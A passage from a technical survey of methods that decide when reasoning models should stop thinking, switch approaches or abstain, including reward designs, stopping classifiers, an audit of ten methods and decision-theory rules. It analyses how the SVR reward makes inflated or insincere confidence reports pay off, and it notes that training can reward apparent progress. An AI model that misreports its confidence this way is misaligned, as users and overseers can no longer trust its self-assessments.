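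The gains were small. Qu and colleagues started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model that averaged 54.5% on five benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 55.0% and the progress bonus raised it to 55.9%, while a simple length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. On a second small model, GRPO added 1.1 points and the progress bonus added 2.2. Qu and colleagues correctly describe the bonus's gain as two to three times that of ordinary training, but the difference is only about one point on each model. The token savings are more impressive. Models trained with the bonus were 1.2 to 1.6 times as token-efficient as models trained on final answers alone. Training with the bonus takes more computation, because the model has to answer from many intermediate points.

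### Penalizing the steps that add least

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combine a progress reward with a length penalty. They divide each chain into steps of about 350 tokens. After step k, they measure ℓ(k), the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. The reward for the step is:

r(k) = max(0, ℓ(k) − highest earlier ℓ) − P × w(k)

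The first part rewards a step only if it takes ℓ to a new high, so a model can't earn rewards by losing ground and then recovering it. P is the total penalty for excess length:

P = (L − L_target) / L_target

L is the length of the attempt, and L_target is the median length of the correct attempts at the same problem. Attempts shorter than L_target have no penalty. The weights w(k) divide the penalty among the steps in proportion to exp(−g(k)/τ), where g(k) is the change in ℓ during the step and τ controls how uneven the division is. For example, with τ = 1, if one step raises ℓ by 1 and another leaves it unchanged, the first gets 27% of the penalty and the second gets 73%.

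Only correct attempts receive these step rewards. Each token gets credit for its own step and every later one, so a preparatory step can earn credit for the progress it makes possible.

This worked much better than a plain length penalty. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average chain shrank from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, while its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model's average chain shrank from 8,283 tokens to 4,072, and its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%.

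Most of the accuracy gain came from parts of the training other than the length penalty. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller model without any length penalty, it still reached 52.5%, using 5,726 tokens. Dividing the penalty evenly among the steps gave the same 53.4% accuracy as the full method but used 4,676 tokens. Directing the penalty at unhelpful steps therefore saved about another quarter of the tokens. A penalty on the whole chain, without step rewards, gave only 48.6%.

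This method's penalty per token depends on the median length of correct attempts at the problem. If the median is 2,000 tokens, an extra 1,000 tokens adds a penalty of 0.5, but if it is 10,000, the same 1,000 tokens adds only 0.1. This is sensible if the model should think longer about hard problems. But as its correct attempts get shorter, the penalty per token rises. The pressure to shorten chains therefore doesn't end at any particular length, and only the rewards for progress and correct answers oppose it.

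### Training a model to report that it has finished

*SVR* comes closer to training an explicit estimate. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) have a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, make repeated attempts at a mathematics problem. After each attempt, the model gives a verdict on its answer and a confidence from 0 to 1 that the answer is right. If the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, for up to ten turns.

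The training reward has one part for solving the problem and another for self-assessment. For a confidence of c, the self-assessment part adds up these terms at each turn, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

- 0.5 × [1 − (c − y)²], for calibration
- minus 0.8 × c, if the verdict is "correct" but the answer is wrong
- plus 0.2, if the verdict is "incorrect" and the answer is wrong
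- plus 0.3 × c, if the verdict is "correct" and the answer is right

The last term is meant to make the model ready to stop when it has succeeded. During training, the model always takes three turns, and the reward doesn't include the stopping threshold or the number of turns. Operators can therefore choose a threshold later without retraining the model.

Across seven benchmarks, SVR got 56.3% of problems right with an average of three turns. When Chen and colleagues instead returned the answer from the same turn for every problem, the best result was 45.0%, so choosing when to stop on each problem added about 11 points. SVR also matched a vote among ten attempts from a GRPO-trained model while using about half the tokens. Without the readiness reward, the average rose to 3.8 turns and accuracy fell by 6.9 points.

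But the stated confidence was far too high. SVR stopped before the last turn on 86.3% of problems, and on 29.9% of all problems it stopped early with a wrong answer. So about 35% of its early answers were wrong, although each had a stated confidence of at least 85%. On the five harder benchmarks, about 45% of early answers were wrong.

The reward itself encourages some of this. The calibration term alone would make an honest confidence the best report, but the other terms change that. Suppose the model believes its answer has a probability p of being right. If its verdict is "correct", its expected self-assessment reward at that turn is highest when it reports:

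c = 2.1p − 0.8 (up to a maximum of 1)

A model that is 80% sure should therefore report 88%, and one that is 86% sure should report 100%. Below about 78%, the verdict "incorrect" gets more reward, so a model that is 75% sure its answer is right gets the most reward by calling it wrong. That verdict may usefully signal that the model should keep working, but it isn't sincere. The exaggeration explains only part of the error, because a model that followed this formula perfectly would stop only when it was at least 79% sure.

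SVR does not estimate how much the next turn would help. Even a perfectly accurate confidence estimate would give only the probability that the current answer is correct, so a model with 40% confidence in its answer will try again whether another attempt is likely to succeed or almost certain to fail.

### Why good stopping doesn't require an honest estimate

RaM, the progress bonus and the stepwise penalty don't train the model to state any estimate. At best, the point where a chain ends shows that the model estimated the benefit of continuing to be smaller than the penalty training applied for it, but not how much smaller.

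Suppose developers train a model with a penalty of λ = 0.00001 per token. If it has learned to stop optimally, it stops when another 1,000 tokens would add less than one percentage point of accuracy. A user who would set the penalty at a tenth of that would want the model to continue for any gain above 0.1 points, but it stops whether the gain would be 0.9 points or zero.

Changing the penalty per token (λ) usually requires retraining the model. Li and colleagues varied how strongly the step rewards counted, and chains on MATH-500 shortened from 3,374 tokens at a low setting to 1,868 at a higher one, but each setting needed its own training run. In principle, someone could train many such models and compare where they stop. If a model trained at λ = 0.00001 stops and one trained at λ = 0.000005 continues the same chain, the gain from the next 1,000 tokens is probably between half a point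 and one point. Training one model to respond to any penalty a user enters would be more practical. The penalty at which this model switched from continuing to stopping would imply an estimate of the gain, although that estimate could be wrong.

The model may also stop at the right point without estimating anything. Suppose that, on the training problems, answers rarely change after the second check. A model that always stopped after two checks would earn almost the same reward as one that estimated the value of a third. They would behave differently only on problems where the third check mattered. High accuracy with few tokens is therefore good evidence that a model has learned when to stop on problems like the ones it trained on, but weak evidence that it honestly estimates what more thinking would add.

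### Attaching a stopping rule to a finished model

Another approach leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a separate classifier to stop it. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) train the classifier to predict whether the model's final answer has already appeared in its chain. To make training data, they collected about 110,000 finished chains and had another language model find where each one first reached its final answer. They labelled every token before that point 0 and the rest 1.

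The classifier is a copy of the model's last layer with a small output attached. It makes a prediction at every token and stops the chain when most of its last ten predictions are to stop. On four sets of mathematics, programming and science questions, it shortened chains by 14% to 55% on average. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the number of tokens by 55% on MATH-500 but by only 14% on a set of hard science questions, where there was less to cut.

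The labels don't depend on whether the final answer is right. A perfect version of the classifier would stop when further thinking could no longer change the answer, which is when the gain from running to the end is zero. It would save computation without improving accuracy. If the model couldn't solve a problem, the classifier would still let it think until it reached its final, wrong answer.

Thought Calibration, an earlier method, uses simpler probes that read the model's activations after each step. As Nagle and colleagues describe it, one version predicts whether the model is correct, and another predicts whether its current answer matches its final one. Developers choose how much risk of a bad stop they will tolerate and set the stopping threshold to match. When Nagle and colleagues retrained these probes, Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on AIME 2025 with the first version, using 82% of its usual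 tokens, and 43.1% with the second, using 55%. The thresholds differed between models, from about 0.65 for Qwen3-8B to 0.82 for a Ministral model of the same size.

### An audit of ten stopping methods

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) compared ten such methods on five models and eight benchmarks in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They had each model write a full chain for every question, then replayed it to each method so that all the methods worked from the same chains. Each method saw only the text up to the current point and decided whether to stop. If it stopped, the model wrote an answer from there.

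The researchers also counted every token each method generated, including the trial answers that some methods repeatedly make the model write to see whether it is ready. Savings that leave out those answers can be misleading. The count excludes the overhead of saving and reloading the model's state for each trial answer, so actual savings could be smaller.

These are the average accuracies on mathematics and science, in percent, for a selection of the methods:

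| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 29.7 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 29.7 |
| Full reasoning | 59.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 74.9 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 59.0 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 74.9 |
| PUMA | 56.4 | 79.9 | 65.1 | 78.4 | 72.0 |
| DEER | 57.3 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 71.5 |
| EntroCut | 57.4 | 77.3 | 70.0 | 74.1 | 70.9 |
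| Thought Calibration | 49.3 | 66.1 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2 | 45.0 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 28.6 |

No method was best overall. Statistical Early Exit, which detects signs of uncertainty in the text, was about as accurate as full reasoning but used a similar amount of compute. DEER and EntroCut rely on how confident the model is about its next words, which takes less compute to check. They lost only one or two points of accuracy on Gemma but 10 to 12 on Qwen3.5-4B. PUMA, which compares trial answers and also uses the preceding reasoning, was more accurate than DEER and EntroCut on three of the models, but generating the trial answers took a lot of compute. Combining the methods by vote didn't solve the problem either.

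TERMINATOR did worst. On R1-Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 74.9% with full reasoning to 28.6%, slightly below the score with no thinking. Most of its failures came from stopping too early. Nagle and colleagues reported very different results, but the audit tested a retrained version of their classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained it only on mathematics problems, whereas the original training also included programming and science. They also placed the stopping labels differently, by searching for the nearest point from which the model could give a valid answer. A model can sometimes guess correctly before it has finished working, so these labels may have taught the classifier to stop too soon.

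The original paper partly supports this explanation. When Nagle and colleagues trained the classifier on one subject and tested it on another, it usually stopped later than it should have, which wasted tokens but barely reduced accuracy. Training on a single subject therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole collapse. The audit is stronger evidence that the method breaks easily when others rebuild it than that the original classifier doesn't work.

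### Code, facts and reasoning that doesn't stop

The methods did even worse outside mathematics and science. On programming problems, DEER cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 53.0% to 44.5%, and EntroCut cut it to 38.5%, only slightly above the 35.6% the model scored without thinking. One difficulty is that a trial answer to a programming problem may be hundreds of tokens long, and its opening lines are mostly standard setup code. Those lines, which are all that some methods check, give little evidence of whether the model has solved the problem.

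On two sets of factual questions, thinking helped less. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4% without thinking and 56.9% with full reasoning. Stopping it partway gave lower scores than either, 46.5% with DEER and 45.9% with EntroCut. On R1-Qwen3-8B, however, both methods beat full reasoning by more than two points. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might fix some of these failures. But a method that needs tuning for every model and subject is much less useful when the questions aren't known in advance.

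Models also sometimes keep reasoning after a stop. The researchers searched the final answers for thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found these signs after nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's early stops, but almost never in gpt-oss-20b's answers. The word search is crude, because "actually" can also appear in an ordinary answer. Still, if a model moves its reasoning into the answer, stopping saves fewer tokens than it seems to, and the answer no longer shows what the model would have said without further thought.

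Early answers often had less reasoning to support them, even when they were right. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score from 10 to 100 how well the remaining chain justified the answer. For correct answers to the TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions, the score fell by at least 9.8 points with every method they scored, on every model. This would make it harder for users to check an answer by reading the reasoning.

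### Testing for losses with random stops

The failures a stopping method causes might reflect where it stops the chain more than anything about the chain itself. To avoid this problem, Nguyen and colleagues stopped chains at random positions and had the model answer eight times from each position. They used 30 AIME problems and between 128 and 196 questions from each of four other benchmarks.

They tested whether accuracy ever really falls as a model continues. With only eight answers at each position, it will often seem to fall by chance. So for each chain, they fitted the best curve on which accuracy never falls, simulated answers from it, and measured the drops that sampling noise alone produced. Averaged over all pairs of earlier and later positions, the drops in the real data were 1.17 percentage points larger than the simulated ones. The largest difference was 3.55 points, for gpt-oss-20b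 on TruthfulQA.

Some losses are therefore real, although small on average. They matter for methods that assume more thinking never reduces accuracy. For instance, one method searches for the smallest sufficient budget by repeatedly halving the range, which can go wrong if a larger budget fails where a smaller one succeeds.

The audit also counted how often a later attempt failed after an earlier stop on the same chain had produced a right answer. On MATH-500, the rate was between 1.6% and 5.2%, depending on the model, close to the 3.6-point loss that Zhou and colleagues measured there. It reached 20.6% for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of recognizing made-up information. This count doesn't separate real losses from lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would fail half the time after any success.

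### Why the audit's oracle gains are so large

The audit also includes an oracle with access to the right answers. For each question, it uses the smallest thinking budget at which the model's sampled answer was right. The oracle raised R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics and science from 74.9% to 85.8%. Across the five models, the average gain over full reasoning was 8.5 points on mathematics and science, 9.2 on programming and 11.1 on factual questions. Zhou and colleagues' oracle gained only 1.8 and 2.5 points.

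Luck probably explains a good part of the difference, because this oracle, like the one Caldarella and colleagues used, can pick out answers that were right by chance. This can happen even when the model isn't guessing. If it has a 50% chance of solving a problem whatever its budget, at least one of six independent answers will be right 98% of the time. Answers from the same chain are not fully independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it could account for much of the gain even on programming problems, where a random guess would almost never work.

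Lucky answers are more likely on multiple-choice questions. To get from 74.9% to 85.8%, the oracle needs a right answer on about 43% of the questions that full reasoning gets wrong. On a question with four options, two independent random guesses would include the right one 44% of the time. Two of the five mathematics and science benchmarks are multiple-choice, and both factual ones are either multiple-choice or yes-or-no. The largest gain was on the factual questions, where R1-Qwen3-8B scored 54.0% with full reasoning and 73.0% with the oracle. Thinking had raised the model's score by less than five points, so it seems unlikely that the oracle's additional 19 points came from real knowledge that the model used in its chains and later abandoned.

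The choice of tasks matters for another reason too. Zhou and colleagues used only mathematics problems, and models may really lose more right answers on other subjects, which would fit the larger gap that Guan and colleagues found on science questions. The random-stop test also found its largest excess on factual questions. But even there, the excess was a few points, not 10 or 20. (The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the test averages over pairs of positions while an oracle chooses the best position for each question.)

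A fairer oracle would choose each question's stopping point using half of the sampled answers and measure accuracy with the other half, so that lucky guesses in the first half wouldn't inflate the measured accuracy. The eight answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected at each random stop would be enough for a rough version of this.

Until someone does that, it is safer to judge stopping methods against full reasoning than against the oracle. The audit's main efficiency score multiplies two fractions: how much of the gap between no thinking and the oracle a method closes, and how few tokens it uses compared with the oracle. If luck inflates the oracle's accuracy and lets it stop sooner, every method's score will be too low. Losses against full reasoning don't depend on the oracle. On Qwen3.5-4B, every method except the one that barely stopped early lost at least ten points in mathematics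 and science.

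## When should a model abandon a line of reasoning?

The stopping rules so far either let a chain run or end it with an answer. A model that is getting nowhere has other options. It can switch to a different approach within the same chain, for example by sorting combinations of coins by the number of quarters instead of just listing them. It can restart with a fresh chain, without the old work, perhaps keeping the old answer in reserve. Or it can give up, by saying "I don't know" or passing the question to someone else. Decision theory has a precise rule for choosing among separate attempts and another for deciding when to give up. Switching within a chain is harder to analyze, and there is some evidence that models do it badly.

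### Pandora's box

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a puzzle known as Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a price for opening it. She knows the odds for every box and keeps only the best prize she finds. She has to decide in what order to open the boxes and when to stop.

Weitzman's solution gives each box an index, g, which depends only on that box. It is the value of a prize in hand that would make her indifferent between stopping and paying to open the box:

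E[ max(R − g, 0) ] = cost of opening

R is the prize in the box. She should open the box with the highest index first, and stop once her best prize so far is worth more than the index of every unopened box.

Zabounidis and colleagues treat chains of thought as boxes in Re-FORC. Opening a box means running a chain for t tokens at a price of λ each, and the prize is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A chain can beat a prize of g only by succeeding, which happens with probability p and improves the result by 1 − g. So p(1 − g) = λt, which gives:

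g = 1 − λt/p

Suppose chain A succeeds with probability 0.4 and costs 0.10 (10,000 tokens at λ = 0.00001), while chain B succeeds with probability 0.2 and costs 0.02. A looks better by itself, with a net value of 0.30 against 0.18. But its index is 0.75 and B's is 0.90, so the rule runs B first and turns to A only if B fails:

- B first: 0.2 − 0.02 + 0.8 × (0.4 − 0.10) = 0.420
- A first: 0.4 − 0.10 + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.408

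The chance that at least one chain succeeds is 52% in either order. The order matters only because the second chain is unnecessary if the first succeeds, and skipping A saves more compute than skipping the other chain.

Re-FORC calculates an index for every unfinished chain and for a fresh one, extends the chain with the highest index by a short stretch, and calculates again. It makes no separate decision to abandon a chain. A chain stops getting tokens when another has a higher index, and it can get more later if the other indices fall below its own. A stronger model is treated as another option, with its own chance of success and a higher token price. If there is no finished answer and every index is below zero, Re-FORC stops. For example, a chain with a 3% chance of success and a cost of 0.05 has an index of −0.67, so it isn't worth starting even when there is no other option.

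On competition mathematics, Re-FORC's best scores were 7.5 to 13.9 points above those of the strongest version of DeepConf, depending on model size. Moving between unfinished chains could beat a simpler version that finishes every chain and decides only whether to start another, but only above about 50,000 tokens per problem. The simpler version did better below about 25,000 tokens, because keeping several chains going uses up tokens before any of them has an answer.

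### How chains differ from boxes

Weitzman's searcher knows the probability of success, p, but Re-FORC has to forecast it. The index is very sensitive to forecast errors when p is small. The training method described earlier could turn a true 5% chance of success into a forecast of about 18%. For a chain with a compute penalty of 0.08, this raises the index from −0.60 to 0.56, making a chain that isn't worth running look well worth it.

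The rule also assumes that the boxes are independent, but two attempts by one model often share a mistake. In an extreme case, B succeeds only on problems where A would too. A's chance of success then falls from 40% to 25% after B fails, and B has no chance after A fails. Both orders are worth 0.30, so starting with B no longer has an advantage. A model that kept using its original indices would also waste computation on B after A had failed.

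The least realistic assumption seems to be that the searcher sees the prize. A model that finishes a chain of reasoning usually can't tell whether its answer is right. Suppose its current answer is 60% likely to be right, and a fresh attempt would be right half the time. The index calculation values the attempt at 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20 percentage points before accounting for the compute used, because it assumes the model will recognize the new answer if it is right and otherwise keep the old one. If the model can't tell which answer is better, it will keep the old one whenever they disagree, and the gain is zero.

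This matters even for a single chain. In the earlier example, the chain's current answer was 75% likely to be right, but the chain had only a 50% chance of ending correct, and finishing it was worth −30 points. The index calculation gives 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.05, or +7.5 points, so it would let the chain run. Developers can partly offset this bias by setting a higher token price, which may be why Re-FORC still saves computation.

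Approaches within one chain are even less like boxes, because the text of a failed approach stays in the context and affects everything the model writes afterwards. That text may contain a useful partial result, or a mistake that carries over into the next approach. Weitzman's proof doesn't cover cases where opening one box changes what is in another.

### When to say "I don't know"

The standard rule for choosing between answering and abstaining comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and abstaining earns a. Answering is then worth p − c(1 − p), where p is the stop-now accuracy, so the model should answer only if:

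p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

When abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, and to 90% if it loses nine times as many. The usual training reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and the model should always guess.

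Passing a question to a colleague is like abstaining with a higher a. Suppose c is 1, the colleague is right 95% of the time, and asking reduces the score by 0.25. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.65, so the model should answer by itself only if it is more than 82.5% sure.

Chow's rule assumes that the thinking is over. For a model that can still think, abstaining becomes a third option in the earlier formula:

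V(b) = max{ value of answering now, value of abstaining, E[V(b′)] − cost(c) }

Low confidence in the current answer is therefore not enough reason to give up, because the model may still recover, as it usually did after the planted mistakes. Thinking longer is also less risky when the model can abstain later. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and another 2,000 tokens offer a 20% chance of an answer that the model can verify. Continuing is then worth 0.18, because the model can still answer "I don't know" if it fails.

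### Betting on whether an answer has settled

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* presents a method that can end a chain by answering or by abstaining. After each paragraph of reasoning, it has the model give a trial answer and counts how many in a row have agreed, up to eight. It then places imaginary bets on a smoothed version of this count. One account bets that agreement is above its recent average, and if this account grows large enough, the chain ends with the current answer. Another bets that agreement is falling, and if it gets there first, the method abstains and leaves the problem to a fallback. Each account starts at 1 and changes after every bet:

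new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × result)

The result is between −1 and 1, and the stake is at most one half. An account like this is called an e-process. If agreement has no systematic trend in the direction of the bets, the bets make no money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.1, the account has to grow tenfold, and the account that bets on falls in agreement needs at least seven falls to do so. The limit holds however often the method checks, which matters because a rule that checks a chain a hundred times has a hundred chances to stop it by accident.

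However, the guarantee covers only the trend in agreement. A model settling on a wrong answer produces the same rising agreement as one settling on a right answer. Across 12 combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks, with α = 0.1, the method stopped 26% of all chains at a wrong answer when they would have reached the correct one if left to finish. With α = 0.01, it did so on 13%.

A weaker limit, α times the account's average final wealth, applies to signals that do have a trend. For the account that commits to an answer, that average ranged from 158 to 1,118, so even with α = 0.01 the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. Lowering α reliably reduced errors, so the setting is still useful for adjusting the error rate, but users can't predict the number of errors from its value.

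Using at most half the tokens of a full run, the new method scored 57.4%, compared with 72.6% for full reasoning. The best version of Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds using 50 example chains, scored 44.1%. When neither method could abstain, the new method scored 56.7% and Conformal Thinking scored 54.5%. Most of the new method's lead therefore came from Conformal Thinking doing much worse once it could abstain. Abstaining raised the new method's own score by less than a point at this limit and by about three points at 30% of the tokens, which makes sense because dropping hopeless problems should matter more when tokens are scarce.

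### Do models switch approaches too soon?

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for leaving a promising approach before working it out. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview started with an approach that would have worked, but left it after 411 tokens, tried 24 other approaches, and finally guessed. On AIME problems, models' wrong responses had 418% more switches between approaches than their right ones and were 225% longer. That comparison can't show that switching causes errors, because hard problems lead to both more switching and more errors.

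Wang and colleagues gave two other models the correct answer and had them judge whether the abandoned approaches were sound. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that a judge considered sound. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judging method wrongly approved about 18% of bad approaches in a test. If those errors are independent, a response with six bad approaches has a 70% chance of at least one false approval, and wrong responses often contain many more than six.

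Their intervention is better evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each new approach, they lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of each one about twentyfold. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its switches were evidently harmful. DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point, from 73.8% to 74.8%, although the number of switching words in its responses fell by more than half. Most of the switches prevented by the penalty probably made little difference. Telling the model to complete every idea, instead of penalizing these words, lowered its score slightly, to 72.4%.

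*SmartSwitch* (2025) reasonably points out that switching isn't a fault in itself, since a model has to be able to leave an approach that fails. *ARBOR* (2026) separated good switches from bad ones using logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks, where a program can check whether an abandoned branch could still have led to a solution. It turned Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains into trees of intermediate results and ran this check whenever the model left a branch. Half of the steps that a search for switching words would flag as underthinking left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution. A blanket penalty on those words would therefore suppress good switches about as often as bad ones.

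They also found that leaving a live branch mostly wastes tokens. After such a switch, the model typically spent 21% of the whole chain elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all. Yet chains with such a switch were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than other chains of the same length on the same task. The model usually found another route or came back. Leaving a finished, correct solution to search for another was more harmful. Between a sixth and a third of failed chains contained a correct solution at some point.

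These results cover one small model, and human annotators confirmed only 32% of the underthinking steps that Li and colleagues flagged. The annotators may have been wrong, because it is hard to tell from the text whether a branch could still succeed. But some of these switches may have been sensible even if it could. Under the index rule, a model should leave a branch that could still succeed whenever another offers a better chance of success for the computation it needs.

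A fairer test would compare the results of staying and switching from the same point. *SteadyThought* (2026) does part of this to create training data. It finds the points where a model switches, prevents further switching, and has the model follow the earlier approach to an answer. It then trains the model to persist when the earlier approach was promising, while leaving it free to switch at other points.

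### Questions that have no answer

Models can also persist far too long with a problem that can't be solved. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school mathematics questions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on the altered questions, compared with 1,226 on the originals, and abstained on only 16.5% of the altered ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 202 tokens on the altered questions and abstained on 46.9%. When asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information, DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

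OpenAI's o1 did better, abstaining on 55.7% of the damaged questions, but it used more than twice as many tokens on them as on the originals.

DeepSeek-R1 had usually noticed the problem. In 95.5% of its chains on damaged questions, it expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average at about the second step. This counts as detection only if the model rarely expresses such doubt about good questions. Its subsequent behavior looks a lot like underthinking, with the word "alternatively" appearing 16.9 times per response on damaged questions versus 1.7 on the originals. Switching too often and failing to give up may therefore be the same habit, because a model that never abstains has to keep trying something else. Fan and colleagues blame training that rewards right answers without limiting length. The one-or-zero reward probably contributes too, since it never penalizes a guess.

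In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) report a milder form of the same problem in open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They told the models that information might be missing and asked them to stop as soon as they noticed that it was. The models were still less reliable at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones. In four of them, reasoning chains averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones, a much smaller gap than DeepSeek-R1's. Versions of the same models without reasoning training were better at abstaining than at answering, which suggests that the reasoning training caused the problem.

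Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people. The 83 participants in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognized most of the unanswerable ones. They had seen examples of both kinds beforehand, so they knew what to look for. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning chain to identify the missing information, but then kept reasoning. Training with a reward for stopping at that point shortened chains by 44%.

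*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) proposes a stricter solution, in which the model first judges whether the question is answerable and must abstain immediately if it decides it isn't. This should work well when it is obvious that information is missing. It is riskier when that is hard to detect, because the model has to decide before it has tried to solve the problem. When Fan and colleagues removed a premise from competition-level questions, even GPT-4o abstained on only 15.4% of them. The model could also judge a hard problem unanswerable and abstain when it would otherwise have solved it.

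### An agent that plans its own thinking

An agent working on a long task faces all of these choices repeatedly. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent at Meta that makes them in a separate process. Workers, which are model calls or coding agents, do the task. A controller goes through four stages in each cycle. It assesses what the workers have produced, proposes what to do next, evaluates the proposals against the remaining budget, and sends out instructions along with whatever earlier work each worker needs. The controller makes its proposals before the budget is mentioned, so that it also considers ideas that would use much of the budget. All the work stays in memory, so the controller can return to an approach it has dropped, much as the index rule allows.

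The comparison agent, called direct control, had the same workers but chose each action in a single call, with the full history in view. Both could make up to 100 model calls per problem on the first three benchmarks below, and 1,200 on ProgramBench, which asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and behavior. These are the scores for direct control and then for the four-stage controller, in percent:

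| Model | Olympiad proofs | ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | LongCoT-mini (long problems) | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The four-stage controller won all 12 comparisons, although several margins are small and the proof benchmark has only 30 problems. Much of the gain seems to come from not stopping too early. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after using about 18% of its allowed calls, and its score stayed near 64% however large the budget was. The four-stage controller had the same budgets but used nearly all of its calls, and its score rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200. But making more calls wasn't enough by itself. With Opus 4.8, direct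 control doubled its calls over the same range of budgets and gained less than three points.

Planning also takes computation, as the theory of metareasoning predicts. With Opus 4.8 and only 400 calls, the four-stage controller scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%. The controller's own calls count against the budget, and in a short run planning doesn't help enough to make up for the calls it uses.

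The controller often judged answers more accurately than the workers that produced them. On olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models. More accurate verdicts make restarting more worthwhile, because a second attempt helps only if the agent can tell which answer to keep.

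Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the memory and the summary of progress together, so we can't tell from their results which change helped. The controller also compares its options in words and never produces a number for the value of a computation. On chess problems, it did worse than direct control. A preliminary look at those runs suggested that extra checking had led the agent to replace correct answers.

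## How can the estimate be exploited?

An estimate that is accurate in testing can fail once a stopping rule, a reward or a bill depends on it, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Stopping rules select for the estimate's largest errors, and training can reward behavior that only looks like progress. Outsiders can plant text that makes a model think for longer, and companies that charge by the token earn more if thinking looks more valuable than it is.

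### Stopping at the luckiest moment

Suppose a chain has ten checkpoints, and the current answer has a 60% chance of being right at every one. A forecaster estimates this chance at each checkpoint, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If a rule picks the checkpoint with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 75%, although the answer there is still right only 60% of the time. The estimate is too high because the largest of ten such errors is typically 1.54 standard deviations above zero.

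Statisticians call this the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that also covers candidates that really do differ in quality. In its simplest form:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, κ is 1.54 for ten candidates, and h² is the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences. In the example, h² is zero. If true accuracy also varied between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of ten points, h² would be one half and σ about 14 points. The highest estimate would then be about 82%, and the true accuracy of that checkpoint would be about 71%. Picking it would be a good decision, but the estimate would be 11 points too high.

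Errors of this size are realistic. In one version of their progress-based training, Qu and colleagues cut each chain where its measured accuracy is highest. They describe measuring accuracy from 20 sampled answers at each point in the chain. If the true accuracy is 60%, sampling alone gives the measurement a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Where accuracy isn't changing, the method therefore cuts the chain at a more or less random place, even though the earliest cut would save the most tokens.

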